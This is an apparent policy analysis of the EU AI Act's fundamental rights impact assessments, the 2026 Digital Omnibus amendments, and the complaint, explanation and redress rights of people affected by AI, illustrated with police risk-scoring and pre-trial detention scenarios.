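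The market surveillance authority still receives the force's FRIA, although Article 27 allows an exemption for what the coalition described as "exceptional reasons of public security". Police have good reason to hide details that would help a suspect avoid detection, but much less reason to hide the fact that they score people for their risk of reoffending, or a summary of how the scores affect those people's rights.

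### A police force buys a risk tool

Suppose a police force buys software that estimates how likely people with convictions are to reoffend, and plans to use the scores to decide which people officers visit at home. Suppose also that the software falls outside the ban because it relies on recorded convictions.

Under the coalition's draft, the force would first identify the people affected: those with convictions, and probably their families and any minority over-represented in police records. It would examine whether visits based on a score are lawful, how they affect privacy and the presumption of innocence, and what it could do about scores that reflect heavier past policing. It would notify the equality body and the data-protection authority, among others, and wait six weeks. If Roma residents faced a particular risk, it would notify an organisation that represents them. If it found no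 adequate way to correct the scores, it could not use the software. If it went ahead, a defence lawyer whose client had started receiving visits could read the results of the assessment. The force would need a new assessment before using the same scores to advise on pre-trial detention.

Under Article 27, the force must still identify the groups affected and the risks to them, describe how officers will oversee the software, and send a completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 does not require it to consult anyone else, and unless another law prevents it, the force can start the visits without fixing the problem in the scores. If it has already assessed a similar case, it may rely on that assessment or on one by the provider. The defence lawyer will find nothing in the public part of the database.

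### Cost and duplication

The main argument against FRIAs while the EU was drafting the Act was that they were unnecessary. EU data-protection law already requires a data-protection impact assessment (DPIA) before risky uses of personal data, and that assessment is supposed to consider people's rights and freedoms in general. Mantelero answers that people who write DPIAs tend to justify their conclusions in data-protection terms, which hides how they weighed other rights, and that in practice they give those rights very little attention.

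Mantelero accepts, however, that the two assessments have a lot in common, since experts carry out both before use and repeat them as circumstances change. The coalition also recognised this overlap, and its draft told deployers to do the FRIA together with the DPIA and publish it as an addendum. The disagreement was therefore over whether a DPIA could replace a FRIA, and Mantelero's second point is the stronger one on that question. A DPIA for the reoffending tool might cover data security thoroughly but hardly mention the presumption of innocence.

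The burden on deployers is a more serious objection. Mantelero thinks that nobody can fully automate a FRIA, because it takes expert knowledge of rights and of the setting, and he notes that there is little experience of such assessments for AI. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) also predicts significant practical difficulties. Deployers also need information from the provider, and Mantelero criticises the Act for not clearly obliging providers to share their own findings on rights. The coalition's version, with its wider coverage, six-week wait and fresh assessment for each deployment, would have been more burdensome than Article 27, but it would also have given more protection. Under Article 27, a police force spends staff time on a document that the public will not see and that does not clearly bind the force.

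### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before the FRIA duty applied, the Commission proposed to amend the Act. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Lawmakers explained in its recitals that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that compliance was a heavier burden than expected. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay but wanted bolder changes, Euronews reported.

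The biggest change for FRIAs is the sixteen-month postponement of Article 27, along with the other high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, which puts the delay at fifteen months, warns that providers may rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. The Act gives them a reason to do so, because it generally exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. The exemption covers every unit of a model that was on sale before the deadline, so a police force that buys an older model of the reoffending tool in 2028 could apparently use it for more than two years without a FRIA.

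The Omnibus also changed how the two assessments fit together. In the 2024 text, the FRIA was to "complement" the DPIA. Now, if parts of a deployer's DPIA already meet one of the duties in Article 27, the deployer may refer to them in the FRIA or copy them into it. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine groups accepted that this could avoid duplication but feared that deployers would declare that the DPIA covered everything. The new wording does not allow that, because the DPIA must meet the duty concerned. Much will depend on how closely authorities check and on the questionnaire the Commission's AI Office must produce.

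The amended Article 77 may make checking harder for equality bodies and similar authorities. They request documents from the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the deployer if necessary. They can still ask the deployer directly where other laws give them that power.

The Commission had wanted to go further and drop a registration requirement. Under the 2024 Act, a provider can escape most of the duties by deciding that its system poses no significant risk, even though its use is listed in the high-risk annex. The provider must then register that decision in a public database. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, a joint letter, pointed out that by the Commission's own estimate, dropping this requirement would save each company about €100. Lawmakers kept it, but providers no longer have to enter their reasons or the countries where they sell the system. The database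 is also late, and Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027.

Coalition members had campaigned against reopening the Act since before the proposal. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), 43 organisations, including Statewatch, argued that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards it was citing as a reason for delay. EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025) had 133 signatories that November, and a letter from EDRi (2026) had 41 in April, shortly before the trilogue. Access Now and Amnesty signed all three, but Fair Trials did not sign any of them or the letter on registration.

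Not all critics wanted the old rules back. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argued that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and that the Omnibus had only gained time. The coalition had moved from criticising Article 27 to defending it. In June 2026, EDRi and its partners called the FRIA "one of the few important safeguards that survived the negotiations".

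## The call for rights and redress for affected people

The body that wants to use an AI system writes its own impact assessment, and the people the system affects may never see that assessment. The coalition therefore also wanted those people to have rights they could enforce themselves. The 2021 proposal gave them no such rights. If police had scored someone with a banned system, neither that person nor an organisation acting for them could have complained or sued under the Act.

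### Gaps in existing law

In EDRi's paper on rights and redress, which Fair Trials helped to draft, the coalition argued that existing laws left gaps in people's protection. EU data-protection law applies only to personal data, and its rule on automated decisions covers only those made "solely" by a machine. Anti-discrimination law protects a limited set of characteristics, and people struggle to prove indirect discrimination by software they cannot inspect. Many do not know that a system was involved. The Commission had proposed that people be told when they were using a chatbot, but not when an authority had used a high-risk system to help assess them.

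For risk scores, the word "solely" matters much more than the limit to personal data, which hardly matters because a score for an individual has to use data about that individual. Fair Trials had pointed out in its earlier policy paper that most AI in criminal justice assists a human decision-maker and so mostly falls outside the rule. National law can also authorise fully automated decisions if it provides safeguards such as "human intervention", a term that Fair Trials considered too vague.

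In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap when it held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. But the case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, not the separate directive for police and criminal justice, and the ruling might not cover a judge who weighs a score against other evidence.

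Lawmakers did not accept that existing law was inadequate. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170*, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whom AI systems harm. That is true of many individual wrongs, but a remedy is little help to someone who does not know that an AI system was used.

### Articles 55a to 55f

The coalition wanted a new title in the Act called "Rights of affected persons". The full wording is in the same unfinished EDRi working draft as the proposal on impact assessments. The table compares this wording with the Act as amended in July 2026.

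| Coalition's proposal | What the Act contains | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 55a: a right not to be subject to banned or non-compliant systems | No such individual right | – |
| 55b: notice to everyone exposed to a high-risk system | Article 26: notice to people about whom a high-risk system makes or assists decisions, with separate rules for law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| 55b: an explanation of significant decisions, on request | Article 86: an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
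| 55c: a complaint, with an answer within three months | Article 85: a complaint, with no deadline | 2 August 2026 |
| 55d: complaints by public-interest organisations, for individuals or on their own initiative | Article 85: complaints by any legal person; Article 110: collective actions for consumers | 2 August 2026; 27 July 2026 |
| 55e: a court remedy against the authority | No specific remedy | – |
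| 55f: a court remedy against the deployer, and compensation | No specific remedy or compensation | – |

Much of the rest of the call depended on Article 55a, which would have let individuals invoke the Act's technical rules. A person could have objected to a score because, for instance, the provider had trained the system on unsuitable data. Under the adopted Act, providers and deployers mostly answer to the authorities. People may still be able to rely on a ban in a national court, since EU regulations apply directly, but the courts will have to decide how far.

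One weakness of Article 55f was that it made the deployer pay for any damage caused by a breach of the Act without providing a matching claim against the provider. A city that bought a faulty system in good faith would have had to compensate residents and then try to recover the money from the seller.

### What an explanation must contain

The coalition wanted deployers to explain the reasoning behind the system's output, the data that had most influenced it, the group in which the system had placed the affected person, whether similar people had received the same result, how far a human had been involved, and how to seek a remedy. Information about similar people would have helped affected people prove discrimination by giving them a comparison. It would also have been the hardest to provide, because deployers would have had to decide which cases were similar and check them.

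Article 86 of the AI Act requires less. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right to an explanation covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can make further exceptions. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

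According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is unlikely to have much practical effect because it is limited to high-risk systems and overlaps with the right in data-protection law. Article 86 does fill one of the gaps that the coalition identified, since it does not require the decision to be solely automated. The European consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it also successfully called for this right.

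### Can organisations complain?

In its April 2024 assessment of the final law, the coalition regretted that public-interest organisations could not lodge complaints with national authorities. But Article 85, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, allows "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to the market surveillance authority. That includes an association such as Fair Trials, which is a legal person and does not have to be affected itself. The Commission reads the article the same way, and its page on market surveillance authorities describes complaints as essential to enforcement.

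The coalition was right that redress under the Act is limited in other ways. Its draft would have let people authorise an organisation to exercise their rights for them, including in court. It would also have let organisations complain about a system that complied with the Act but violated fundamental rights, whereas Article 85 covers only breaches of the Act.

In Amnesty International's copy of the assessment, the coalition also complained that the remedies lacked "teeth". The coalition's own draft required the authority to investigate and report the outcome within three months, and allowed the complainant to go to court if it did not. Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. An authority could apparently receive a well-founded complaint, note it for a future inspection and never tell the complainant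 what happened, although national administrative law may require more.

Approved organisations can also bring some collective lawsuits, because Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws they can enforce under the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions. But that directive only protects consumers against traders. It might help people whom a lender's credit-scoring system has wrongly rejected, but it would not cover suspects' claims against the police.

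### Rights that apply only on paper

The Act's remedies may become available later than the dates in the table. When lawmakers postponed the duties on high-risk systems, they left the articles on complaints and explanations at their original date of August 2026. However, the exemption for older systems may delay these rights too, because the amended Article 111 applies it to the Act's rules generally and to all "operators" of those systems.

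Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes deployers in its definition of operators. If the exemption is read literally, nobody can yet demand an explanation under Article 86, because every high-risk system now in use predates December 2027. A court might find that reading too harsh, since lawmakers chose to let Article 86 apply in 2026. The exemption does not cover the bans on prohibited practices, so it does not limit complaints about them.

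### A score and a decision to detain

Suppose that in 2028 a judge orders a man held in custody before his trial for burglary. His lawyer suspects the judge saw a software-generated score predicting that the man would reoffend. Suppose also that the software is new enough for the whole Act to apply, and that the Act classes it as high-risk but does not ban it.

The lawyer first has to find out whether there was a score. He or she cannot look it up in the EU database, because police entries are in the non-public section. Article 26 generally requires deployers to inform people, but for law enforcement it refers instead to Article 13 of the 2016 directive on police data (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 13 requires authorities to publish some general information and to give individuals more in specific cases. National law can allow authorities to delay, restrict or omit the individual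 information to protect an investigation. The coalition had accepted that police might need exceptions, but only where strictly necessary in a specific case. Secrecy is harder to justify for this man than for someone under covert surveillance, because he already knows that the police are investigating him.

If the lawyer learns that there was a score, the next problem is whom to ask about it. Article 86 covers only a decision "taken by the deployer". If the court itself uses the software, the judge's order probably qualifies. But if the police run the software and pass the score to the judge, the police are the deployer and the judge makes the decision, so the man may have no right to an explanation from either. The coalition's draft would have avoided this problem by requiring deployers to explain any significant decision made with the help of their system.

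The lawyer could also complain to the market surveillance authority. For AI systems used in policing and justice, the Act requires this authority to be a data-protection authority or a body with equivalent independence. It could examine the software's documentation and the deployer's impact assessment, and might find that the system breaches the Act. But market surveillance must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity, so the authority could not overturn the detention order. It also does not have to reply before the trial.

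Only the criminal courts can release the man. Another EU law, the 2012 directive on the right to information in criminal proceedings, entitles detained people or their lawyers to the documents essential for challenging their detention. The lawyer can argue that these include the score, the data behind it and an account of how the software works. The court then has to decide whether the lawyer is right, and how much weight to give a forecast alongside the evidence in the case. The lawyer should ask early, because deployers may be free to delete the system's logs after six months.

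Fair Trials argued in its policy paper that authorities should tell defendants about any AI system that may have influenced a decision, at any stage from investigation to sentence. It said they should also disclose everything needed to contest the system's findings, in a form a layperson can understand, and give the defence access to technical experts. Judges should give full individual reasons for any decision that a system influenced. The AI Act leaves most of this to national criminal procedure, so a defendant's chances will depend heavily on the country where they are detained.

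The coalition's six articles would not have solved this either. They provided for complaints, lawsuits and compensation, but did not regulate disclosure to the defence or the use of a score in a criminal case. An answer within three months may be soon enough in a welfare dispute, but it is slow for someone in custody. The March 2022 policing statement had come closer to what this man needs by demanding challenges through criminal procedure. That route is also better in principle, because a criminal court can consider the score with the rest of the evidence and act on its conclusion immediately.

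If the man is later acquitted, he may want compensation. Article 55f would have given him a claim against the deployer for any breach of the Act that harmed him. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees compensation for unlawful detention, but detention can be lawful even if the court relied on a flawed score. Otherwise, he would depend on data-protection law and whatever his country offers people who are detained and then acquitted.

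### The Advisory Forum

Civil-society organisations also wanted a part in enforcing the Act. It provides for an Advisory Forum, in which companies, researchers and civil society advise the Commission and the national governments on how to apply the Act. Applications to join closed in September 2025, but seven months later the Commission had not announced the members.

In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals complained to the head of the Commission's AI Office. ECNL coordinated the letter, which appears in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty signed, but Fair Trials did not. The signatories called the Forum the only formal channel for such advice. They wrote that without it, influence depended on contacts and experience in Brussels, which disadvantaged groups working with the most affected communities.

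The European Commission announced the appointments on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026), the Forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants for two-year terms, and five permanent members, including FRA itself. The Forum first met on 19 June, after the EU institutions had agreed to postpone the high-risk duties. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* adds that it also missed work on the guidelines for high-risk systems.

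The Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). One represents commercial members. The other, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, represents non-commercial members and works for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the April letter. The Forum can question the AI Office about enforcement, but its role is advisory, so it does not replace a complaint or a lawsuit.

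The right to complain had existed for only four months by early December 2026. Article 85 does not require authorities to publish complaints or their outcomes, so a complaint about a police system could remain unknown unless the complainant announced it. For now, Article 85 is probably most useful to organisations for complaints about prohibited practices. Fair Trials, for example, could ask an authority to examine a tool that scores children on their risk of offending, without first finding a child who knows about their score.
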